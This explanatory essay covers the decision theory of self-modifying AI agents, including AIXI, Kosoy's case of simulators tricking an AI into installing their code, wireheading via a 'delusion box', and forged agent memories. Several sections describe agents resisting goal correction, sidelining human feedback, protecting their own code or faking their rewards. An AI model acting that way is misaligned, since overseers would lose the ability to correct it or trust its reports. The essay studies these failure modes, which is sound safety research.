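# Self-modifying agents and manipulated observations: when should an agent irreversibly rewrite its own code?

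## An agent that predicts what it will see and can rewrite itself

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions to pursue a goal. A self-modifying agent can also alter itself by editing its program, changing its goals or installing a different program in its place. It decides whether to do so as it decides anything else, by predicting what will happen. An agent that acts on a false prediction ordinarily sees the result and does better next time. After a rewrite, the original agent may not get that chance, because the result goes to different code.

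Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of safe AI, described such a case to Daniel Filan in 2022 on the podcast AXRP, in the episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. In her example, an AI gives up its own code because of a prediction that somebody else designed to make it do so. The example depends on how an idealised agent forms and uses its predictions.

### Predicting and choosing

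In the usual model, the agent takes an action at each step and the environment responds with an observation. The growing record of both is the agent's history. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines an agent by its policy, a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. The agent also has a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible next observation, given a history and a proposed action.

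A hypothesis here has the same form, a complete rule that gives the probability of each next observation, given past observations and actions. The laws of physics alone are not a hypothesis in this sense, because they describe fields and particles, whereas the agent sees, say, the pixels of a camera. A hypothesis built on physics also needs a bridge rule, which specifies which physical events are the agent's observations.

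The agent does not know which hypothesis is right, so it spreads its confidence over many. A hypothesis's weight before any observation is its prior, and its weight afterwards is its posterior. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the rule for Bayesian updating, which takes the agent from prior to posterior. The agent multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis assigned to what then happened, and divides the results by their total so that the weights again sum to one.

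Suppose a lamp shows green or red once a minute. Green has probability 0.5 each time under the "fair" hypothesis and 0.9 under the "biased" hypothesis. The agent starts with weight 0.8 on fair and 0.2 on biased. After seeing one green light, it multiplies each weight by the probability of green under that hypothesis, which gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. It then divides both by their sum, 0.58, to get new weights of 0.69 for fair and 0.31 for biased.

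The agent needs a rule for choosing actions as well as beliefs. The standard rule is to maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent scores every possible outcome with a number, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and adds the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the agent can bet on the next light, winning 1 if it is green and losing 2 if it is red. Declining the bet is worth 0.

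| Green lights seen so far | Weight of "biased" | Probability that the next light is green | Expected utility of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.58 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.68 | +0.04 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.74 | +0.21 |

The agent turns the bet down until it has seen two greens. For longer plans, the sum must include later utility, so Everitt and colleagues define an action's value as its expected immediate utility plus γ times the expected value of the resulting history. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the agent prefers early utility to late.

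If a hypothesis assigns probability zero to something that the agent then sees, its weight drops to zero and stays there. But if two hypotheses have assigned the same probabilities to everything the agent has seen, the ratio of their weights stays where their priors set it, however long the record grows. For example, another hypothesis about the lamp might match "biased" for a thousand minutes and then predict an explosion. After nine hundred minutes of watching, the ratio of its weight to that of "biased" would still be the ratio of their priors.

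### The universal prior and AIXI

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed the universal prior, which covers every computable hypothesis, meaning every rule a computer program could carry out. The weight of a hypothesis halves with each extra bit needed to describe it, so the biased lamp's four-to-one handicap corresponds to a description two bits longer. Many read the prior as a formal version of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that the prior solves the problem of formalising inductive inference.

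A theorem supports the enthusiasm. The error of a prediction can be measured by its log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that, on any sequence, the total log loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight. If the true hypothesis has prior weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent will lose at most 100 bits more over the whole future than if it had known the truth from the start.

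But the bound limits only the total error, so an agent could incur all 100 bits of it on one confident, wrong prediction and predict well ever after. That would be a good record for a forecaster, but it wouldn't help an agent that had risked everything on that one prediction.

Sterkenburg is also sceptical of the larger claims. No computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, because for any such predictor one can build a computable sequence that it never learns, by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave probability one half or less. So a universal predictor must be uncomputable. The measure of simplicity also depends on the choice of a reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. For a given sequence, two choices of machine can yield probabilities in any ratio. This matters for Kosoy's example, which depends on one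 hypothesis having a shorter description than another.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, as an uncomputable agent that maximises expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, each weighted by the universal prior. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the formula. It includes every program that reproduces the observations and rewards so far, given the actions so far, and weights each program by 2 to the power of minus its length. For each possible future, it adds up the rewards to the end of the planning period. It then works backwards to the present, averaging over the environment's possible responses and choosing the best action at each of the agent's turns. Theorists use AIXI as a model of what a very capable predictor and planner would do.

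### Outside the environment, or part of it

That backward calculation picks the best action at every future step by the agent's present standard, so it assumes that the same maximiser will still be choosing. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, therefore describe AIXI as a Cartesian dualist, meaning that nothing that happens in the environment overwrites its policy. They compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is running him.

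Demski and Garrabrant draw the same contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world, so she cannot hold a complete model of it in her head. She is also made of the same stuff as the world, so she can change herself and other things can change her. Demski and Garrabrant call Emmy's situation embedded agency, and any AI that runs on a physical computer shares it.

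One response is to change what the hypotheses are about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes with the agent inside, so that the agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Most of the classical theory does not do this, and one consequence is that the prior of an agent of AIXI's type gives the agent's own point of view a special place in the universe before it has seen anything. In Filan's interview, Kosoy imagined someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. A physicist would find it absurd that the laws of nature change when one particular camera goes dark. But for an agent of AIXI's type, "ordinary physics until all my pixels are black, and something else afterwards" takes only a few more bits to describe than ordinary physics alone, because "all my pixels are black"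 is a very short description in terms of the agent's own input.

The awkward combination, and the one that Kosoy's example needs, is an agent that reasons like Alexei and lives like Emmy.

### Rewriting as an action

An agent can decide whether to change its own code the same way it decides on any other action. It predicts what will follow and makes the change if that has the highest expected utility. Everitt and colleagues model this by giving every action two parts, something done to the world and the name of the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that leaves itself alone names its current policy each time.

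Self-modification, in this sense, replaces the agent's policy, the rule that determines how it acts after every possible history. Learning doesn't require a new policy, so an agent that behaves differently on Tuesday because of what it saw on Monday may still be following the same one. Self-modification may be deliberate, as in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. It may also be accidental, and Everitt and colleagues count a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer as an example of self-modification.

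Self-modification is also unusual because it determines how later actions are chosen. In the model, the initial policy selects only the first action. That action names the policy that selects the second, and so on. An agent that buys the wrong stock can sell it when the price falls, but an agent that installs the wrong policy leaves its successor to decide whether to correct the mistake. The successor may have different goals, different beliefs, or no interest in why it was created.

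This is how a rewrite can become irreversible, meaning that no later policy can recover what was lost. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives a very simple example. An agent earns 1 at every step for as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever, whatever it does. Kosoy calls such a state a trap, and here the word also covers the action that leads to it. A second world is the same except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent without prior knowledge cannot tell which world it is in until it acts, and by then it may already be in the trap, so no algorithm does well in both worlds.

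Many guarantees in the theory of learning agents assume that this difficulty doesn't arise. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that an agent can recover from any error. Trying everything is a sensible way to learn under that assumption but is fatal without it. Kosoy notes that algorithms that keep exploring at random eventually enter every trap they meet. In Plaut and colleagues' example, a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

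An agent can undo some rewrites. If it swaps in a faster search routine and keeps a backup, it can restore the old routine later. A rewrite is dangerous when the successor has no reason to restore the old code and nobody else can restore it.

### The replacement case

Kosoy's example concerns an AI in our universe whose prior favours short descriptions. Intelligent agents in another universe, which has simpler laws of physics, want control over ours. They know that people here are building a powerful AI, and they simulate it receiving the same observations it receives here. One of the AI's hypotheses is therefore that its observations come from that simulation. Kosoy argues that this hypothesis can have a shorter description than ordinary physics with its cumbersome bridge rule, so it can end up with almost all the weight. A prior that gives large weight to such hypotheses is called malign.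 Kosoy credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with setting out the problem.

The simulators influence the AI only because it predicts what it will see next using a hypothesis in which they decide what it sees. They send no messages and break into no computers, and nothing else passes between the universes.

If the hypothesis makes a prediction that turns out false in our universe, the AI will notice and the simulators will lose their influence over it. They therefore have to make the simulation match our world until the moment that matters, and only then make it differ. In the simulation, something wonderful happens if the AI replaces itself with a particular AI that has different source code, and something horrible happens if it doesn't.

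The AI is almost certain that the simulation hypothesis is true, so it expects replacement to turn out far better than refusal, and it installs the new code. The wonderful thing does not happen, which refutes the hypothesis. But by then the AI that believed the hypothesis has been replaced by one that does whatever the simulators want.

Filan offered a variant that needs no refutation. The simulators could threaten a terrible penalty for any departure from a long list of instructions, and an AI that always obeyed would never find out whether the penalty was real. Kosoy agreed that this makes matters worse. She also admitted that the problem sounds absurd at first, but said she had found it more convincing the more she thought about it. She presented the case as a story, without a theorem, and each of its steps can be disputed: that the simulation hypothesis gains so much weight, that the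 promise and the threat can outweigh every other consideration, and that the AI can replace itself on its own authority.

Suppose that all of them hold and the AI must decide what to do. It updates correctly on everything it has seen and picks the action with the highest expected utility, so if it goes wrong, it has not miscalculated. Its designer faces a different question and has more options. The designer could have given the AI another prior, another rule for choosing, a duty to consult someone, or no power to install that successor. Each of these changes would also affect rewrites that an agent should make.

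## When an agent should change its own code

An agent that plans ahead has a reason to keep its goals. If a chess program's goal is to win, a successor with the same goal can be expected to win more games than one with a different goal, so changing the goal is usually a mistake by the program's current standard. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will therefore have a basic drive to preserve its goals.

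The argument assumes that the agent predicts what its successor would do and scores the result by the agent's current goals. An agent that doesn't do both may rewrite itself badly. The agent need not be attached to its goals or dislike change.

In 2012, Bill Hibbard mathematically defined an agent and showed that under at least one of its best policies, it never modifies itself. But Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent may rate several policies equally highly, and Hibbard's result doesn't rule out harmful rewrites under the others. They wanted a result about every best policy, because a designer needs to know that the agent will avoid harmful rewrites whichever one it follows.

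### Three ways to value the future

Besides changes of policy, Everitt and colleagues study utility modification, in which the agent chooses a new utility function and its successor then acts optimally according to that function. An agent can give its successor any behaviour this way, because for any policy there is a utility function that assigns maximum utility whenever the latest action is the one that policy would have chosen.

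In the model, the agent can make any rewrite at any time. No real machine has that much control over itself, but a guarantee that holds for such an agent also holds for one with fewer opportunities to rewrite itself.

How an agent uses its ability to change its own code depends on two details of how it calculates value. It can score a future event by its present utility function or by the one it will have by then. It can also expect either its present policy or the one it has installed to choose its later actions.

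In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. After each move, it receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent discovers that, because of a bug, typing a particular string replaces its utility function with one that gives 1 to everything.

For example, suppose good play earns 0.8 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Good play forever is worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8, and the highest possible total is 10. Suppose also that the agent can trigger the bug without making its current move worse. Its successor will be equally satisfied with any move, so assume it types nonsense, which is worth 0 by the original standard.

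| Type of agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy expected to choose later moves | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one held at the time | Present or installed | 8 | 10 | Switches |
| Ignorant | Present | Present | 8 | 8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Present | Installed | 8 | 0.8 | Keeps its goal |

The hedonistic agent values a future of complete satisfaction at 10, the most that any policy could offer it. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in any environment, switching to the utility function that gives 1 to everything is an optimal policy for such an agent. After the switch, it might not care whether anyone shuts it down. In the worst case, it would care only about surviving to keep receiving its new score, and it could be hard to stop.

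The ignorant agent judges the future by the right standard but doesn't realise that changing its code will change how it acts. It sees no difference between modifying itself and staying the same, so it may modify itself by accident. Designers who treat an agent as separate from its environment, as in AIXI, typically build agents of this type.

The realistic agent expects 0.8 from its current move and nothing from its successor, so it leaves the bug alone.

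### What a realistic agent gains by rewriting itself

The main theorem applies to an agent whose first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation. At every later step on the path the agent actually follows, its current policy chooses an action as good, judged by the original utility function, as the one the first policy would have chosen.

In the proof, the agent considers a successor that would act worse than the original policy after some possible observation. It could instead make the same move in the world and keep the original policy. The move has the same effect on the world either way, so keeping the original policy is at least as good after every observation and strictly better after at least one. The agent therefore never installs the worse successor.

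This agent may still modify itself, but it gains nothing by doing so, because its policy already gives the best action after every possible history. The practical reasons for a rewrite come from factors outside the model, such as limits on computing time and memory. A program might rewrite itself to do the same things faster. Everitt and colleagues give this as a reason not to penalize self-modification in the utility function, since it would be hard to write a penalty that spared the useful rewrites.

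The guarantee is only as good as the original utility function. If the designers got the goal wrong and try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist. If they intended the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent will prefer a successor that has stopped learning. It may also remove any routine that makes it explore at random, because exploration usually lowers expected utility, and then keep false beliefs about the world that exploring could have corrected. The theorem also does not cover an agent that keeps its goal but tampers with its input, for instance by making the chess program report false wins.

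It also rests on an assumption that Everitt and colleagues call modification-independence. If two histories differ only in which policies or goals the agent has installed, the agent must assign them the same utility and make the same predictions from them. The proof uses this assumption to treat the world as responding the same way to both options. The paper treats the assumption as mainly technical, and reasonable as long as the environment's responses can't depend on changes inside the agent.

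### Small mistakes that grow

Real agents don't always find the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model and the assumption of modification-independence but allows the agent to be suboptimal in several ways. It measures the damage at a later step as the difference between the best value still attainable from that step and the value the agent's policy at that step will attain.

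Self-modification is worrying when an agent chooses slightly suboptimal actions. An ε-optimiser picks an action whose expected value is within ε of the best. If it can't modify itself, it stays within ε of the best in every situation it could reach. If it can, its expected loss at step *t* may be as large as ε/γ^(t−1), capped at the whole attainable value, 1/(1−γ).

This happens because the agent discounts future losses. At the first step, it multiplies a loss at step *t* by γ^(t−1), so if it tolerates an error of ε today, it will tolerate a much larger one far enough ahead. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the possible loss is 0.29 at step 11, 2.4 at step 31 and the maximum of 10 by step 45.

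Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit, using a long chain of policies in which each installs the next. With the numbers above, the policies take an action worth 1 for 44 steps and an action worth nothing from then on. At the start, the loss from step 45 onwards is discounted to 10 × 0.9⁴⁴, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance of 0.1. At step 45, the policy in charge loses all the reward it could have earned. The first agent met its standard of near-optimality, but that standard didn't require it to choose successors that would also meet it later.

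For someone who really values the future at that discount, the loss is small, and as judged at the start it never exceeds ε. But designers often discount because planning far ahead takes too much computation, and they may care about step 45 as much as step 1. Tětek and colleagues think this second case is more likely. Their bounds describe the worst case, and they do not claim that every such agent would deteriorate this far.

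An agent may instead have an error of knowledge, such as a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong belief, or a discount factor that makes it too impatient. If it always chooses the action it considers best, the possible loss is the same with or without self-modification and does not grow over time. The agent won't install a successor that it considers worse, so the original error persists but new ones don't accumulate.

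If the utility function is wrong by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1−γ). With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.01, that is 0.2 out of a possible 10. For beliefs, ε is the most by which the agent misjudges the probability of any event at the next step. The agent then loses at most 2/(1−γ) − 2/(1−γ(1−ε)), or about 1.65 with the same numbers. An error of one percentage point in the beliefs can therefore cause a large loss, even though self-modification doesn't make it worse.

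### Rewrites that damage learning

A practical program also has to learn from limited data, and a rewrite that looks better on the data it has now can make it worse at learning. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) calls this the utility-learning tension.

The simplest illustration is a program that sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. With a polynomial of degree one, the program's answer can change only once along the line. Each extra degree allows another change, so the program can fit its data at least as well and often better. If it raises the degree whenever the fit improves, it can end up fitting all the noise in the data and have no sound basis for predicting the next case.

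The standard measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree one have a VC dimension of two, because they change sign at most once and so can't produce the pattern plus, minus, plus. A family is learnable, in the standard sense used here, if some procedure, given enough examples, will very probably find a predictor almost as good as the best in the family. The number of examples needed must not depend on how the data are distributed.

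Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying program keeps this guarantee if and only if there is a finite limit on the VC dimension of all the versions it can reach, combined. Limiting each version separately is not enough, because a version that contains only one predictor has a VC dimension of zero, but an unlimited collection of such versions could together produce any labelling.

They also prove that some programs will cross the limit, but they assume a utility function that directly rewards extra capacity and a supply of edits that increase capacity without worsening the fit. Few designers would reward capacity for its own sake. Without that reward, they show only that a program may cross the limit if nothing prevents it. A program that loses the guarantee also won't necessarily fail. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern deep learning often works far better than worst-case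 theory predicts.

Their remedy is a rule with two gates. The first is a fixed cap on capacity, chosen before anyone looks at the validation data, which are examples set aside for testing. The second accepts a rewrite only if the error measured on those data falls by at least 2*e* + τ, where *e* is the most that measured error can differ from true error and τ is a chosen margin. True error then falls by at least τ, even if both measurements are off by *e* in the misleading direction. This also limits how often the program can rewrite itself. If its true error starts at 0.30, the best achievable is 0.10 and τ is 0.02, it can accept at most ten rewrites.

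The guarantee fails if the program can edit the gates. The program may have reason to edit them, because the cap will sometimes block a change that raises its utility. Wang and colleagues say that an outside mechanism or a further gate must protect the gates, and that they have not solved the resulting regress. They also assume that the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, so the rule does not protect against someone who controls the data and can change them after the rewrite.

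*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extends the same concern to correction by people. Its example is a program that learns from both task rewards and human feedback, and edits its learning rule until the feedback has almost no weight. The program keeps getting better at its task while corrections have less and less effect. A small synthetic study in the paper illustrates the pattern. Visible competence stays nearly unchanged as the response to correction weakens, though the paper does not claim to have confirmed this in deployed systems.

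### When the world rewards a rewrite

In all these models, the environment does not respond to the agent's code, but real environments often do. Suppose a bank will trade only with programs that have installed a certain security module. A trading agent is then right to expect the bank to treat it differently after installation, even though this belief violates modification-independence. If the trade is valuable enough, the agent should install the module.

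Kosoy's replacement case violates the assumption in the same way, except that the prediction is false. The agent may make the same move in the world whether it installs the simulators' code or refuses it, so that the two choices differ only in the successor. Yet it expects a great reward if it installs the code and great harm if it refuses. The step in Everitt's proof that compares the two successors in the same world therefore fails.

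For example, suppose the chess agent is a realistic agent that gives weight 0.95 to a simulation hypothesis and 0.05 to the ordinary world, where the simulators' code is useless at chess. The simulation hypothesis predicts a reward of 1 at every later step if the agent installs the code, whatever its successor types, and 0 at every later step if it refuses.

| | Simulation hypothesis | Ordinary world | Expected value |
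|---|---|---|---|
| Install the simulators' code | 9.8 | 0.8 | 9.35 |
| Keep the present code | 0.8 | 8 | 1.16 |

The agent installs the code. If the ordinary hypothesis is true, it has exchanged a value of 8 for 0.8. The agent still scores the future by its present utility function and knows that another policy will be in charge, so it hasn't become hedonistic or ignorant. Its utility function also satisfies modification-independence, because it values only the rewards predicted to follow the rewrite, not the rewrite itself. Only the agent's belief violates modification-independence. Omohundro's argument gives the agent no reason to refuse, because it depends on a successor with the same goal being better at achieving it, and the simulation hypothesis predicts the opposite.

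Utility in this example is limited to between 0 and 1 per step, so a large promise alone can't persuade the agent to install the code. An agent that normally earns *g* per step installs it only when the simulation hypothesis has weight above *g*/(1+*g*). This threshold is about 0.44 for an agent that earns 0.8 and about 0.09 for one that earns 0.1, so an agent that is doing badly is easier to tempt. Without a limit on utility, a large enough promise could persuade the agent at any weight above zero.

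The result about slightly wrong beliefs doesn't help here, because Tětek and colleagues bound the loss by the agent's largest error after any possible history, including histories it has never experienced. A simulation hypothesis may predict everything correctly up to the rewrite and be almost completely wrong afterwards. With an error of 0.95 and γ at 0.9, their formula gives a bound of about 17.9, which is more than the 10 that the agent could lose at most.

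A designer could try to restore the assumption by building an agent whose predictions are not allowed to depend on its rewrites. That agent would be wrong about the bank, and it would be safe only from hypotheses that attach the reward to the part of the action that the model labels as a rewrite. Tětek and colleagues note that for an agent embedded in its world there is no clear boundary between the rewrite and the rest of the action, and it may be impossible to define what counts as self-modification. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a robot that changes its code by plugging itself into a computer terminal. The simulators could promise their reward for the movement of the robot's arm rather than for the rewrite.

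## What counts as a manipulated observation

The chess agent that installs the simulators' code has never received a false observation. Every position and reward it has seen came from the ordinary world. It is wrong only about what will happen next, so an engineer who guarded its sensors and checked its records would find no problem.

A manipulated observation is one that someone chose, or that the agent believes someone chose, in order to influence the agent. The same reading can be innocent or manipulated, depending on the reason for it. Suppose a heating controller reads 25 degrees in a room that is at 20. If the thermometer fluctuates at random, the reading is noise. If the thermometer works properly but hangs in the sun, the controller makes an ordinary error when it treats the reading as the room's temperature. If the landlord holds a match under the thermometer to keep the heating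 off, the reading is manipulated.

The controller can average out noise by taking more readings. It can correct for the sun once it detects that the readings rise every clear afternoon. Neither method is reliable against the landlord, who can choose his readings based on whatever the controller has learned to do.

Manipulation takes three forms. In self-delusion, the agent alters its own inputs. In tampering, another party alters the agent's inputs, memory or code. In the replacement case, the inputs are genuine, but the agent's best hypothesis is that simulators write them.

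### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, model self-delusion with a "delusion box", which stands for any mechanism that lets an agent change its own inputs. The agent's action consists of an ordinary action in the world, which they call the inner environment, and a program that the box runs on the inner environment's output before the agent sees it. At the start, the program passes everything through unchanged.

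*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies the same idea to reward. A "self-delusion function" turns an inner reward, which the agent never sees, into the reward it observes. The agent is not deluded only while that function leaves every reward unchanged. The word "wireheading" comes from experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to activate a wire connected to their brains' pleasure centres.

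Ring and Orseau give the box to four idealised agents modelled on AIXI. The agents differ in what they value and how they weigh the future.

| Agent | What earns utility | What it has the box produce |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward it observes, from 0 to 1 | A constant reward of 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | The shortest run of observations that satisfies the goal |
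| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | A sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out as many hypotheses as possible | Nothing, in the long run |

The reinforcement-learning agent first has to learn that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it gives to this, and let *r* be the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box gives an expected reward of more than *P* per step. Leaving it alone gives at most *Pr* + (1 − *P*), which assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box once *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), if not sooner. That threshold is 0.83 for an agent that expects an average reward of 0.8 and 0.53 for one that expects 0.1. As in the replacement case, the threshold is lower for an agent that is doing badly.

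The goal-seeking agent needs far less confidence to use the box, because it halves the value of its goal for every step of delay. Suppose the goal takes ten steps to reach in the world but only three with invented observations. Reaching it in the world is worth 2⁻¹⁰ and using the box is worth at least *P* × 2⁻³, so the agent will use the box even if *P* is only 1%.

The prediction-seeking agent expects a complex world to surprise it many times before it learns the pattern, while a sequence it wrote itself will never surprise it. Once it gives more than half its weight to worlds that contain a box, it replaces its real observations with predictable ones.

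The knowledge-seeking agent wants to be surprised. It wrote the box's program, so every hypothesis that includes a box predicts the same output, and only observations from the inner environment can help it choose between them. Ring and Orseau argue this for an agent that already knows which environment it is in, and they expect a learning agent to behave similarly. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) limits the argument to cases where the agent cannot already predict the environment and the box's program cannot generate all observations at random with equal probability, since a box with its own source of randomness could supply endless surprises.

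In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard objects that knowledge-seeking agents have very specialised utility and discount functions. Designers want agents for many purposes, few of which amount to learning as much as possible.

Nobody deceives these agents. The reinforcement-learning agent predicts that it will see a reward of 1, and it does. The fault is in its utility function, which depends only on the reading and not on what the reading was supposed to measure. Better predictions would only help the agent find the box sooner. Ring and Orseau remark that even Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would use the box. The chess agent has the opposite problem because it expects a reward that will never arrive.

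### When the environment can change the code

So far the agents have nothing to lose by deluding themselves. Ring and Orseau then move the agent's code into the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. An outside device runs whatever code is there. For comparison, they add a survival agent, which earns 1 at every step while its original code is intact and 0 otherwise.

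The survival agent can become too cautious to learn. In one example, whenever the agent chooses action 0, the environment deletes the agent's code for one step and then restores it. Once the agent gives this rule enough weight, it never chooses 0 again, so it will not find out if the rule later lapses. The untested penalty in Filan's variant of the replacement case works the same way.

The reinforcement-learning agent comes to behave exactly like the survival agent, at least in the simple setting that Ring and Orseau analyse. The only code that can replace its own in that setting is a "simpleton", which repeats one action and sets the box to output 0. The original agent can collect a reward of 1 at every step for as long as it runs, so it only needs to keep running. The box changes only its reward, so the agent can still watch the rest of the world for threats to its code.

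The goal-seeking agent has a harder choice because it must replace its observations to fake reaching its goal, and then it can't see danger coming. Ring and Orseau expect it either to pursue the goal in the world or to find a safe place first and use the box there. It might make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. The prediction-seeking agent faces a similar dilemma, because it needs information to survive and every real observation may cause a prediction error.

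The knowledge-seeking agent also protects its code, because it would stop choosing informative actions if it became a simpleton. The threat of modification makes it more timid, but it does not value survival for its own sake, so it keeps investigating the world. Ring and Orseau conclude that such an agent may be the best suited to be an artificial general intelligence because it behaves as its designers specified. This is a modest standard, since an agent that values only knowledge can meet it and still have no reason to care how its experiments affect others. Ring and Orseau present most of their claims as "statements" with supporting arguments rather than as proven theorems.

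### Counterfeit memories

Tampering can also affect the agent's memory. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), the environment can rewrite the agent's record of past actions and observations, but not its code. This might happen by accident, as when a car crash causes amnesia, or because another agent does it for its own purposes. Only the second case is manipulation, although the same definitions cover both.

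The agent initially acts as if everything in the history stored in its memory, called the visible history, happened. A visible history is true if it has always contained one action and one observation for each step so far, and if each new version has extended the previous one without changing it; otherwise, it is counterfeit.

The agent can prove that some histories are fake because it knows its own policy. If its memory records that it opened a door in a situation where its policy was to keep the door shut, someone or something has altered the record.

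Orseau and Ring show that an agent can pass the test even when the environment has altered its memory. Suppose the environment lets the agent act for ten steps, erases the last five and changes the last observation that remains. The agent hasn't yet acted on the changed observation, so every action in the record still fits its policy. The environment can repeat this forever. After 1,000 steps, the agent will remember about 500 and the environment will have altered its memory 100 times. The environment will also have received the agent's responses during the steps the agent no longer remembers.

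An agent with a reliable watch would notice the missing steps, so Orseau and Ring also consider forged memories of the right length. After long enough, a prediction-seeking agent settles into behaviour that an ordinary program can compute, so the forger can invent an entire past and fill in the actions correctly. In their construction, the observations in the agent's memory are all 0s at one step and all 1s at the next. The memory keeps alternating, and every version passes both tests. A reinforcement-learning agent can be fooled in the same way in worlds where it stops exploring. It could try to encrypt its memories, but only in a world that lets it write to its own memory.

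The knowledge-seeking agent does better. Orseau and Ring argue that no environment can forge this agent's history more than a finite number of times without detection, because no environment can keep predicting the agent's actions. If one could, the agent would never test what follows the actions it doesn't take, so it would fail to rule out hypotheses that, by an earlier theorem, it must rule out. They admit that this argument has a gap, because a forger might be able to transform a genuine history into a false one without predicting anything. Even if the argument holds, it allows a finite number of undetected forgeries, and a single false memory could be enough to make the agent do something irreversible.

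All these agents have unlimited computing power, so greater intelligence would not help them. They can detect a forged memory if it contains an action they would not have taken, but otherwise they may have no evidence of the forgery. This test is less reliable for an agent that modifies itself, because an earlier policy may have chosen the actions in its record. Orseau and Ring leave open what happens when the environment can change the code as well as the memory.

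An agent that knows about tampering can sometimes do better by acting at random. Suppose there are two possible actions, and the environment keeps resetting the agent's memory to the same state. From the third step on, the environment gives a reward of 1 only when the agent takes a different action from the one it took at the second step. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it gets no reward. An agent that flips a coin gets the reward about half the time.

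But such an agent must also decide what its memory is evidence of. Orseau and Ring propose that it weigh each possible environment by its prior probability and by how often and how early it would produce the present memory. The agent's past actions complicate this, because they depended on earlier memories that it can no longer check. Orseau and Ring avoid an infinite regress by averaging over every sequence of actions the agent could have taken, and suspect no perfect method exists.

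### Choices that follow from a continuous history

Kosoy ran into a similar problem while designing an agent that chooses a whole policy at once, including what it would do with every possible memory. She told Filan that the agent may wake with certain memories and not know whether the events happened or someone is simulating it with those memories already in place. If it has to allow for both, it can't learn anything with certainty.

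For example, suppose a harmless test shows which of two valves is safe. Opening the safe valve gives a reward of 1, opening the other gives −2, and leaving both shut gives 0. The agent remembers that the test pointed to the left valve. Either this memory is real and the left valve is safe, or the agent is a copy that was started with a planted memory and only the right valve is safe. The agent thinks these two cases are equally likely, so opening either valve has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. It therefore leaves both shut and gains nothing from the test.

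Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, respond by limiting what the agent counts as its own choice. The agent takes responsibility for an action only if it reached that point through a continuous history, meaning that the universe has run the agent's code at every earlier stage it remembers and that each remembered action is one the code would have chosen at that stage. Similarly, if the agent consults an external computer, it takes responsibility only where that computer has given correct answers.

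The continuity is logical rather than physical. If someone switches the agent off overnight and restarts it with the same record, its history is still continuous, but a copy that someone starts at step 1,000 with 999 invented steps has no such continuity. When the agent compares policies, it treats the copy's actions as outside events it cannot control. In the valve example, the copy's loss no longer counts against opening the left valve, so the agent now values that choice at 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and makes it.

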